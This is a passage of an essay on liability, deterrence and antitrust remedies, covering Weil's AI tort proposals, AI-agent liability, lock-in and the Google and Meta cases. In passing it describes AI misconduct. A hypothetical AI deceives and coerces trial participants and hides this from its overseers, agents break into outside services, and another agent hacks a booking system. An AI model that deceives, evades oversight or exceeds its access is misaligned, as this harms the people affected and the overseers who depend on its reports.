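In other cases people go on dying after the correction, because the exposure has already happened. A ban on asbestos keeps new workers from breathing in the fibres, but neither a ban nor a court order can remove them from someone who breathed them in for twenty years and may develop cancer decades later. Doctors may be able to delay some of those deaths, and damages can at least reach these victims while they are alive.

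## Whether the threat of paying later prevents the harm

The $49.5 million a jury awarded could do nothing for Samya Stumo, but the prospect of such awards might make a manufacturer more careful years before anyone boards the aircraft. This is the best argument for relying on after-the-fact correction even where harm is irreversible, because a penalty that deters harm does not have to repair it. If everyone who could cause a fatal accident expected to bear its full cost, they would take every precaution worth its price, and courts would rarely have to act.

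### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a contractor can pay £200 for a survey that shows where the pipes are. Without it, there is a 1% chance that digging will cause a £50,000 flood. The expected harm is £500, so the survey is worth buying. A contractor who would certainly have to pay for any flood will buy the survey out of self-interest.

But wrongdoers often escape. If only one flooded household in four manages to identify the contractor and win in court, his expected payment falls to £125, and skipping the survey saves him money. The usual answer in economics is a multiplier:

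damages = harm ÷ probability of having to pay

In this case the contractor would owe £200,000 each time a household won. He would still pay nothing for three floods in four, but his expected payment would return to £500. The extra £150,000 is a form of punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. One household in four receives four times its loss and the others nothing, so the rule deters harm much better than it compensates victims.

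The formula is the same whether or not anyone can undo the harm, but it works only if all of the harm is counted. American awards for a death usually leave out the years the victim would have lived, so even a firm that expects to pay every award in full may spend too little on safety.

Deterrence also has to be more dependable when the harm is irreversible, because no court can put things right if the threat fails.

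### When lawsuits work better than rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares the threat of lawsuits with safety rules set in advance. He names four considerations: whether officials or the people creating the risk know more about it, whether a wrongdoer could pay for all the harm, how likely anyone is to sue, and what each system costs to run.

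Liability often has an advantage over regulation because the people doing the risky work know more about it. A contractor knows his own crew and the street he is digging up, while an official writing one rule for the whole city has to guess. But a health agency that has studied a solvent may know much more about its long-term effects than a small workshop does. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because courts deal only with cases where something goes wrong.

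The other considerations favour regulation. People who can't pay, or whom nobody will sue, have little reason to fear damages, but an inspector can stop them before they cause harm. Lawsuits are especially unlikely when the harm takes decades to appear or is spread thinly over many people.

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability deters less because some wrongdoers are never sued or can't pay in full.

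Irreversible harm often comes with problems that are among the four considerations, although irreversibility itself is not one of them. An accident that kills thousands of people costs more than most firms own, and a firm that releases a slow-acting poison may have closed by the time the effects appear.

### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell studied people and firms that cannot fully pay the damages they owe. Suppose a chemical firm has $50 million in assets and runs a 2% risk of an accident that would cause $1 billion in harm. It could cut the risk to 1% for $5 million.

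| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected payment by the firm | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets could spend $5 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The precaution would prevent $10 million in expected harm, twice what it costs, so society should want it. But the firm can lose only its $50 million, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by just $0.5 million, and the firm skips it.

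Higher damages make no difference, since a firm that can't pay $1 billion can't pay $4 billion either. The $5 million precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $500 million to lose, because 1% of $500 million is $5 million.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A firm that buys the precaution therefore avoids liability, so $250 million in assets would be enough to make the purchase worthwhile. This advantage depends on the court knowing that the precaution existed and that a reasonable firm would have taken it.

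Scholars have often used "judgment proof" both for wrongdoers who can't pay and for those nobody catches. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating the two. The distinction matters because multiplying damages can deter a rich firm that often escapes suit, but not a poor firm that is certain to lose in court.

Insurance can supply the missing money. If the law made the chemical firm insure against the full $1 billion, a fair premium would be $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it, so the firm would spend $5 million on the precaution to save $10 million in premiums. But Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this works only if insurers can observe how careful a firm is. If they can't, careful and careless firms pay the same premium, and insurance weakens the incentive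 to take care. Insurance requirements can also shut out firms that have little money but would do more good than harm.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

After a large enough catastrophe, a lawsuit may be impossible even if there is money to pay damages. The courts may have stopped working, the company that caused the harm may no longer exist, and in the worst case no victim is left to sue.

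Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has tried to design a liability system for such risks from AI. He said in the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million a life, that covers about 1,000 deaths.

Weil also imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At the same $10 million a life, the expected harm to the world's eight billion people is $80 billion, more than the company's expected gain of $50 billion. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss of its own value is only $1 million. Its owners would die too, but their deaths are a tiny part of the total loss.

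Weil (2024) proposes collecting the money earlier, after a near miss, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. (Tort law covers most civil wrongs other than breach of contract.) He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all.

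Suppose the court then finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. A company that expected such awards would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe before deploying the system.

Weil's proposal goes further than the ordinary multiplier, which makes up for real harms that never reached court, because it would charge for a harm that never happened. He acknowledges that current American law is a long way from allowing this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and judges are wary of awards that are many times the compensation. In his example, the ratio would be 200 to 1. He thinks state courts have the power to change the law, but he would prefer legislation, because the rule can affect what companies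 do only if they know it beforehand.

The example may also understate how large the awards would need to be. If only one in ten deployments this dangerous ended in a lawsuit, a company facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay only $200 million per deployment. Weil wants the awards in cases that reach court to cover the expected loss from all such deployments, which here would require awards of $20 billion, twice what he thinks insurers usually cover. Near-miss damages can therefore be too large for a company to pay, which is the judgment-proof problem they were meant to avoid.

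Weil adds two other measures. One is strict liability, under which courts don't have to decide what reasonable care is in a field where good practice isn't settled yet. It also rewards companies for finding new precautions, whereas a negligence rule mostly requires them to use established ones.

The other measure is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for systems that could be more dangerous. A company could deploy a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the company's investors put up enough capital instead. The insurer would decide more cautiously than a developer who doesn't believe in the risk. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends a similar combination for the United States, with strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory cover for some uses and wider punitive damages.

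### Objections to near-miss damages

The proposal depends on near misses, which Weil calls warning shots. If a system's first serious failure is the catastrophe, there is no earlier, smaller harm to sue over, and a company that expects this has little reason to fear punitive damages. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his method would not work for such risks, although he sees no strong reason to expect them to be typical.

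Events have partly supported Weil. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into several outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Porcaro (2026) calls the reported loss of data, which consisted of answers to a test, "fairly benign" in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. So small failures do sometimes come before large ones. But this is weak evidence about a system that behaves well until it can do serious damage, a possibility Weil himself mentions when he discusses the clinical trial.

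Another difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. A jury that put the risk of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2% would cut the punitive damages from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk relies on an estimate of its size, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator has to make that estimate before the system is in use, while a jury can learn from how the system failed. He also thinks errors in juries' estimates are acceptable as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low.

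That last reply is correct only for a company that can pay any award. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, but half of all juries would award $0.2 billion and the other half $3.8 billion. The average award is still $2 billion, but a company with $2 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only $1.1 billion. Random errors therefore weaken deterrence even when juries are fair on average.

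Companies might also learn to prevent only the small accidents. The drug company could train its system never to lie to volunteers without doing anything about its tendency to hide misconduct from its overseers. This would stop the lawsuits but leave most of the larger danger in place, and it would also remove the warning that small accidents provide. Weil proposes making punitive damages highest where the precautions that would have prevented the actual harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. That is the right target, but the jury would have to estimate a second quantity, which is probably even harder to estimate than the first.

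Some harms fall outside Weil's scheme. He doubts that election interference would usually lead to a successful claim. A foreign developer may have no assets in the victim's country for a court to seize, and governments are often immune from suit. Even when governments can be sued, their officials tend to care more about political consequences than damages.

### The case for putting regulation first

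Weil was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Lawfare, 2024), in which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give tort law a secondary role. They want it to fill the gap until there is proper regulation and to support that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation.

The threat of liability may not prevent harm, partly because responsibility can be hard to prove. If a criminal uses AI to steal a woman's bank login, she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was. A company may also have too little money to pay for the harm it caused (the judgment-proof problem), and judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the harm is so enormous. Cases can take years or even decades, and most viable claims settle, so courts issue few rulings that other companies could use to predict their own liability.

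The threat of damages does little to restrain a company that is sure nothing will go wrong, and the companies that release AI systems most eagerly may be those that most underestimate the danger. A negligence rule may also discourage a company from looking for risks in its own system, because a record of what it found could help a plaintiff later. Strict liability would reduce that problem, but van der Merwe and colleagues worry that it could discourage useful innovation, since AI also benefits people who never pay the developer. Weil would rather subsidise those benefits directly than let developers impose risks on others for free.

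They do see advantages in lawsuits. Courts can judge each case on its facts when rules have fallen behind the technology, and an industry may find it harder to influence judges in many states than to influence one agency. In a solo article, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence law for the large general-purpose models behind today's AI, as long as regulation remains limited.

Weil's strongest argument is that a regulator has to know which precautions work, and in his view nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Liability leaves developers, who have most of the expertise, to find out. This argument is persuasive for harms that people can recover and learn from, but the Lawfare side has the better case on irreversible catastrophes, because a jury's extra knowledge comes from an accident that has already happened. The insurance requirement, which applies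 before deployment, is the part of Weil's plan that works best against catastrophe, and he admits that it is partly regulation.

### Who pays when an AI agent does the harm

The threat of having to pay for harm will not deter a company that expects someone else to pay. When an AI agent causes harm, the party held liable could be the developer of the underlying model, the cloud provider, the business that customised and deployed the agent, or the user who gave it the task. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives a minor example from Australia, where a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

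The Trump administration wants existing law to settle questions of AI liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, took a similar position on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, because companies could use such language to avoid blame for results they caused. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, people would not ask "what do we do about the tool?" He thinks it is too early for new laws. Within a week, news outlets reported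 that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for safety.

Ferguson's comparison works well for a company that sets its own agent a task, but less well when a developer's model misbehaves while a customer is using it. Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, partly because the tool's users, not Rytr, would be deceiving people.

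Criminal law has a larger gap. The main US hacking statute covers people who "intentionally access" a computer without permission, but an agent may break in without any human intending it. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned in October that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible. This warning is too broad if it includes civil liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer could plausibly be liable for negligence if a user told its model to make money and the model hacked into bank accounts.

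Negligence is hard to prove, though. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers, so victims would have to show that the company was careless. Another law professor, Anat Lior, was more optimistic, saying that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

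Companies are finding it harder to argue that the AI acted alone. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a California statute signed in October 2025 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

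An EU product liability directive that takes effect in December 2026 will also make it easier for people to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, Axios reports. A separate directive on AI liability was proposed but, as Tran notes, never adopted.

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill with strict liability for catastrophic harm. The institute complains that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller businesses that can hardly test or fix the model. Porcaro would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity,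 which already carries strict liability.

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) observed in December that the legal position of developers is especially unclear for now. This uncertainty weakens deterrence just as a low chance of being caught does. A developer who thinks it has a one-in-five chance of losing in court will count only a fifth of the damages.

### Deterring an AI-run organisation

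Clear rules about blame would still not help if the organisation could not pay for the harm. Suppose an entrepreneur puts $50,000 into a company whose AI agents buy and sell industrial chemicals. Each year there is a 1% chance that a wrong delivery will cause $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the entrepreneur's expected loss is only $500 a year. If the company goes bankrupt, he can register another one and start the same agents with the same instructions.

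Thinly funded companies existed long before AI. Courts sometimes make owners pay for the wrongs of an underfunded company, but limited liability normally protects them. AI agents make it easier to start again. When an ordinary firm closes, it loses trained staff and working relationships, and its managers lose their jobs. A new company running copies of the old one's agents can keep nearly all the know-how. Closing a company is about the harshest thing a court can do to it, but an owner who can copy the agents may lose little beyond his original stake and have only some paperwork to do.

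If a fault in a company's agents caused the harm, and copies of those agents run 200 other companies, closing the first company leaves the fault in the other 200. To prevent the same harm elsewhere, someone has to change the shared model or its instructions, or stop all the copies.

AI agents might respond to penalties if their owners tell them to maximise profit after expected fines. They would then do the judgment-proof calculation, perhaps more accurately than a human manager, and skip the $5 million precaution for the same reason. Human managers sometimes pay for safety that isn't profitable because they fear prison or couldn't live with having killed someone. Prison is no threat to an AI agent, and whether the agent has anything like scruples depends on how its developer trained it.

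Deterrence therefore depends mostly on the people who own and run the organisation. A large retailer that runs its warehouses with agents has assets and a brand to protect, and its executives want to keep their jobs, so the threat of damages can deter it much as it does now. Someone who owns 1% of each of a hundred agent-run companies loses little when one fails and may never ask why it did. Even an owner who loses a fortune might not know what to change if nobody in the company understands how the agents make their decisions.

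Insurers could press such owners to be careful, but some are withdrawing coverage. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the law* reports that since January 2026 the standard liability policy in most of the United States has allowed insurers to exclude harms from generative AI. Insurance relies on most customers not having losses at the same time, but an agent can attack thousands of systems that share a weakness at once.

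Insurers also find it hard to tell which customers are careful. Li, an actuary, describes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* how an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was not easy to work out what the agent had done and why. Li sees thin records and unpredictable behaviour as the main obstacles to pricing this kind of cover. Better records would let insurers see which permissions a company gave its agents and charge more for the dangerous ones.

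## Restoring competition after one firm has taken a market

If a company breaks the law to capture a market, the threat of a penalty has already failed, and a court can only try to repair the harm. A judge can order the company to stop, but that may change very little, because markets are prone to lock-in, a state that persists because leaving it has become too difficult or expensive, even if another would be better. The harm still looks much easier to repair than a death, since the customers are still there and other firms could still make the product.

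### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the mechanism in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer chooses once, and every choice makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers. For example, a telephone network with more subscribers gives a new subscriber more people to call, and a popular engine has more mechanics who can fix it.

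To any one buyer, a technology is worth a fixed amount that depends on taste, plus r points for each earlier adopter:

value of A = a + r × (adopters of A)

value of B = b + r × (adopters of B)

A buyer who likes B better will still choose A if A's lead in adopters is more than (b − a) ÷ r, where b and a are how much the buyer values each product on its own and r is the value each adopter adds. If the buyer prefers B by 10 points and each adopter adds 1 point, the buyer will choose B when A is 8 adopters ahead but A when it is 11 ahead.

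If the other kind of buyer prefers A by the same 10 points, everyone follows their own taste while the lead is 10 or less, and the lead drifts up and down like a running count of heads against tails. It eventually reaches 11, after 121 buyers on average. From then on both kinds of buyer choose the leader, so the lead grows with every sale. Nobody could have known at the start which technology would win. Without the extra value from earlier adopters, the market would have stayed split roughly in half.

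The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 points to the first buyer and gains 1 point with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does every later buyer. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 20 points, but B would have been worth 34 if those buyers had chosen it.

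Suppose A's maker got its lead by illegally keeping B out of the shops for a few weeks. If a court forbids this once the lead has reached 11, the violation will stop, but buyers will keep choosing A. To reopen the contest, someone would have to pay buyers to take B. With a lead of 11, winning over one buyer is enough, which costs about 11 points on average. If a hundred more people have bought A in the meantime, the lead is 111, and the next 101 buyers in a row must be won over, which costs about 6,200 points. Real markets can't be measured this neatly, but this is roughly why a court that could reopen a market in the first year may be unable to do so by the tenth.

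### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that harmful lock-in is much rarer than Arthur's model suggests. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they point out that history often decides between outcomes that are about equally good, so nobody loses anything. People may also settle on a technology that later turns out to be inferior, although nobody could have known this at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a real failure only when people could have known that another choice was better and still got stuck with the worse one. They find hardly any convincing examples.

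They expect it to be rare because an inferior standard is a business opportunity. Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model. An owner of B who could see that it would eventually be worth 34 points could sell it below cost to the first few dozen buyers and earn the money back later, or rent it out or offer refunds. Buyers can look ahead too, and may pick the product they expect others to pick.

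The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived despite a faster layout patented by August Dvorak. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviews the evidence. The best-known test in Dvorak's favour, a wartime US Navy study, had serious flaws, and Dvorak himself seems to have been involved in it. A 1956 government test found no advantage in retraining typists on his layout over giving them more practice on QWERTY.

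This is a good reason not to assume lock-in whenever one firm has most of the customers. But their remedy works only if the owner of the better product can reach buyers and raise money. If the leader has used unlawful contracts to block access to customers, a rival can't overcome lock-in by offering discounts. So the objection is weakest in the cases courts have to deal with, where the leader has shut others out.

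### Seventeen years to undo a merger

A company can also capture a market by buying its rival. Baer (1996), who then ran the FTC's competition bureau, described an example in a speech. El Paso Natural Gas was the only outside supplier of gas to California when Pacific Northwest Pipeline started looking for customers there, and El Paso promptly bought it. The Justice Department challenged the purchase. After seven years of litigation, the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up Pacific Northwest "without delay", but the divestiture took another ten years.

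The sale eventually worked, according to a government lawyer who handled it. But gas customers in the western United States had gone without the competition for 17 years, and the sale could not undo that loss. A firm ordered to sell a profitable company has a strong reason to delay. El Paso reportedly made about $10 million for each year it kept the company, or some $100 million in the decade after it lost in the Supreme Court.

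Mergers are also hard to undo for practical reasons. According to a congressional report that Baer quotes, during litigation the buyer replaces or sells the acquired firm's equipment, combines the firm's technology and trademarks with its own, and moves or dismisses the firm's staff. Lawyers call this scrambling the eggs. By the time a judge orders a sale, the acquired firm may no longer exist as a separate business.

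Elzinga (1967), in *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases*, examined how often the government had restored competition in 39 cases it had won or settled under the merger law of 1950. He judged the results by whether the firm that came out of the case was independent, whether it was a viable competitor, and how long the process had taken. On his main scale, which leaves out time, he rated the relief as successful in 6 cases, sufficient in 4, deficient in 8 and unsuccessful in 21. The relief had therefore failed to restore much competition in roughly three-quarters of the cases.

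Baer gives a harsher figure, citing Elzinga's later article, *The Antimerger Law* (1969), for the finding that relief was deficient or unsuccessful in 90% of cases. The difference is probably that Baer's figure counts delay. Elzinga's thesis has a second scale that also counts delay, and it puts more than three-quarters of the cases in the worst category alone. Baer mentions only four good results, and the other 35 of the 39 cases make 90%. If delay explains the difference, six of the ten cases that looked acceptable on the first scale had taken too long.

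In three of the four cases with good results, the government had stopped the merger before it went through. The fourth was a purchase of shares, which a buyer can presumably sell again if it has not yet combined the two businesses. So on the stricter scale the government had almost never undone a full merger well, even though it won about 90% of its merger cases in that period. Elzinga describes this with a phrase from Justice Robert Jackson, that the government "has won a lawsuit and lost a cause". Congress responded in 1976 by making companies report large mergers in advance.

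Elzinga's cases are old, and he rated whether a working competitor came back, which is not quite the same as whether customers paid less. But the obstacles he listed are still relevant. The government had trouble rebuilding a firm that another had absorbed, deciding which parts to split off, and finding a suitable buyer, so it often settled for orders about how the merged company must do business. Elzinga found these orders ineffective and difficult or costly to enforce.

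### Three cases against technology companies

American judges have recently ruled on three attempts to break up large technology companies, and refused all three. The table gives the dates.

| | Google search | Google ad technology | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 20 October 2020 | 24 January 2023 | 9 December 2020 |
| Ruling on whether the company broke the law | 5 August 2024: yes | 17 April 2025: yes | 18 November 2025: no |
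| Ruling on the remedy | 2 September 2025 | 2 September 2026 | None |
| Time from complaint to last ruling shown | 4 years 10 months | 3 years 7 months | 4 years 11 months |

These times leave out the period before the government sued. Correction lag starts when the harm starts, and Google had been making its unlawful search agreements for more than a decade by the time the judge ruled against it. The rulings on remedies do not end the lag either, since an appeal can change or delay them.

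### Google search

Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks to make its search engine the exclusive default on their products. Judge Amit Mehta explained in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that these deals kept rivals from getting enough queries and data to compete.

The mechanism is close to Arthur's. More users give a search engine more data about what people look for and click on, which improves its results. Better results attract more users and more advertising money, which pays for the next default agreement. According to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Google was spending more than $26 billion a year on these agreements, which closed about half of the search market to rivals. Its share of American queries rose from 80% in 2009 to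 nearly 90% in 2020. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6%. Investors stayed away from search, which Mehta had described as a "no fly zone" for venture capital, so rivals could not easily get the kind of early subsidy that Liebowitz and Margolis have in mind.

Bing is the default search engine in Microsoft's browser on Windows desktops, and Mehta found that the extra queries had made it nearly as good as Google there. This is some evidence that rivals could still recover if they got enough users or data.

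Mehta tried to provide some of both. His order bans exclusive agreements and stops Google from tying its payments to a default position for more than a year at a time. Google must share part of its search index and its data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, and must supply them with search results and ads while they develop their own technology. The order lasts six years.

He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser because Google had not used it to carry out the unlawful restraints. He also refused to ban payments for default positions because he thought a ban would almost certainly do serious and sometimes "crippling" harm to the companies that receive them, and could harm their customers too.

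Another reason was AI. No witness at the first trial had described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the hearing on remedies did. Mehta thought chatbots might prove to be "game changers", though he noted that no rival had yet taken any market share from Google and that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines. He added that judges should be humble about predicting the future of an industry they have no expertise in.

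Nobody can say what search would look like today if Google had never made its default-search agreements, so nobody can describe what full restoration would be. Bing might have a third of the market, or a company that never found investors might be ahead of both. An appeals court acknowledged this problem in its 2001 decision in the government's case against Microsoft, writing that no one could "confidently reconstruct" how a product would have developed without the unlawful conduct. American courts therefore settle for trying to reopen the market, take away what the company gained by breaking the law and prevent a repeat.

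The same uncertainty affects how strong a remedy a court will order. As the Justice Department describes the rule, a court can order a firm to stop its conduct on weak evidence that the conduct helped maintain the monopoly. A breakup generally requires clearer evidence of a significant causal connection. Google argues on appeal that Mehta should have worked out how much rivals would have gained without the conduct and restored only that. The government replies that this would reward a monopolist for making the past impossible to reconstruct. That seems right to me as a matter of incentives, though it leaves the judge guessing how large the remedy should be.

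The government's own appeal is about the payments. Mehta had recognised that phone makers will tend to stay with Google if it can keep outbidding everyone else. The Justice Department argues that he should have asked whether competition could recover without a ban before considering the harm to Google's partners. It warns that newcomers may lose the opening AI has given them if Google can use its monopoly profits to hold them off. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes a filing in which the states say that Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

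Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for the ruling to be put on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The government filed its own appeal in February. The two sides then asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The remedy is still not settled more than six years after the complaint.

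### Google's advertising technology

The other Google case concerns the software that fills the advertising space on news sites and other web pages. Publishers manage this space with a Google program called DFP, and a Google exchange called AdX auctions it to advertisers. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to use DFP if they wanted proper access to AdX, which many of them needed. The government asked her to make Google sell both.

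Judge Brinkema called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She ordered Google to make its products work with competitors' technology and to give publishers more data about ad auctions. Montoya (2026), a critic of the ruling, explains the judge's reasons in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Brinkema thought that separating the products would be too complex, that rules about Google's conduct could achieve the same result, and that courts don't usually order a sale in cases about tying one product to another. She also objected that the government had no buyer lined up. Interested companies had testified, but they couldn't commit before examining the business.

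How long a breakup would take was a large part of her reasoning. According to Digiday, she said at the trial that nobody could confidently predict what the market would look like in three to five years, and that Google would probably get a breakup suspended while it appealed. An obvious buyer such as Microsoft would need its own antitrust review. In her ruling, she added that AI might change the market before a long breakup was finished.

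This reasoning makes some sense, since a sale that isn't completed until 2032 might restore competition in a market nobody uses any more. But it also makes a court's own slowness a reason to choose a weaker remedy. El Paso profited from delay after it had lost, and Google may have benefited merely because delay was expected.

By contrast, the European Commission's position on the same conduct was that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). Montoya is also sceptical of rules about conduct, because the government had presented evidence that Google invented new tactics whenever it dropped an old one. Brinkema replied that courts don't order breakups merely to be certain that a company won't break the law again. Her order runs for six years, although the government had asked for fifteen. Elzinga's experience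 with orders of this type gives reason to doubt that hers will work, but the merged companies he studied rarely had a court-appointed monitor reading their code, and software can be easier to open to rivals than a pipeline.

Publishers may still get compensation. Gannett, the Daily Mail and many other website owners are suing Google for damages in New York, and Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that they have asked the judge not to postpone their trial while Google appeals. Compensation suits this loss fairly well, because a publisher that was underpaid for its advertising space has mainly lost money. Compensation would do less for a local newspaper that had to close in the meantime, or for the town it served.

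### Meta and the case for leaving it to the market

Facebook, now Meta, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both purchases at the time and did not block them. In December 2020 it sued to undo them, arguing that Meta had bought its rivals to protect a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family.

Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly now, whatever had been true in the past, and hadn't. People had changed how they used Meta's apps, and Americans now spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers, much like those on TikTok and YouTube. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025, many of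 its users turned to Meta's apps. Boasberg concluded that TikTok and YouTube competed with Meta, and that Meta's share of a market that included them was too small for a monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

The ruling fits an argument that Frank Easterbrook made in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), shortly before he went from law professor to federal appeals judge. Courts can err by allowing a harmful practice or by forbidding a useful one. Easterbrook thought the second mistake was worse and gave three reasons.

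He began by observing that most business practices, including many that look odd to a judge, are useful or at least harmless. Someone who knows little about a practice will therefore usually be right to allow it.

Easterbrook's best-known reason is that markets are likely to correct monopoly power sooner than courts correct their own errors. A monopolist that charges high prices gives other firms a reason to enter the market, so its power tends to wear away. But a ruling that wrongly bans a useful practice binds other courts and keeps every firm in the country from using it, and the benefits may be lost for good. Easterbrook accepted that the market's correction can take a long time and that people lose out while they wait.

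Easterbrook also thought that monopoly often costs society less than a lost improvement in efficiency. Suppose a practice raises prices by 10% in a market with $100 million in sales, and buyers purchase 10% less. The lost purchases would have been worth only about $0.5 million more to buyers than they cost to make. If the same practice cuts production costs by 1%, it saves about $0.9 million on everything still sold. Society as a whole gains, but buyers are worse off because they pay $9 million more. Easterbrook treats that $9 million as a transfer to the seller, and his calculation leaves out products that nobody develops because of the monopoly.

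The FTC's lawsuit against Meta is good evidence for his view about timing. The FTC waited almost five years for a verdict, during which TikTok became one of Meta's main competitors. If a judge had broken up Meta in 2021, the order would have been designed for a market that was already disappearing.

Boasberg found only that Meta had no monopoly in 2025. He left open whether it had held one earlier, so the ruling does not establish that a monopoly wore away. If Meta did hold a monopoly for several years after buying Instagram, users lost whatever an independent Instagram would have offered them in those years, and the ruling does not remedy that loss. If courts consider only the present, defendants also benefit from delay, since every year of litigation gives the market another year to change.

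TikTok was an unusual entrant too. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had plenty of money and had bought Musical.ly, an app already popular with American teenagers, and moved its users to TikTok. In Arthur's terms, TikTok didn't have to win its first adopters one by one against Meta's lead. AI chatbots may challenge Google in a similar way, because people started using them for other tasks before they used them to search. A small company with a better way of sharing photos doesn't have existing users to bring with it.

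Search is a difficult case for Easterbrook because Google's share was higher in 2020 than in 2009, despite profits that should have attracted anyone able to compete. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, thinks the judges in both Google cases gave too much weight to hardship and, in the search case, to competition from AI. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government. He is right at least that a threat to a monopoly is not yet competition, and Mehta saw no loss of Google's market share.

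Courts have corrected some of their own mistakes much faster than others. In 1967 the Supreme Court made it automatically illegal for manufacturers to restrict where dealers could resell their goods. It dropped that rule after ten years, which is less time than Google has led search. Its 1911 ban on minimum resale prices lasted until 2007, longer than almost any monopoly.

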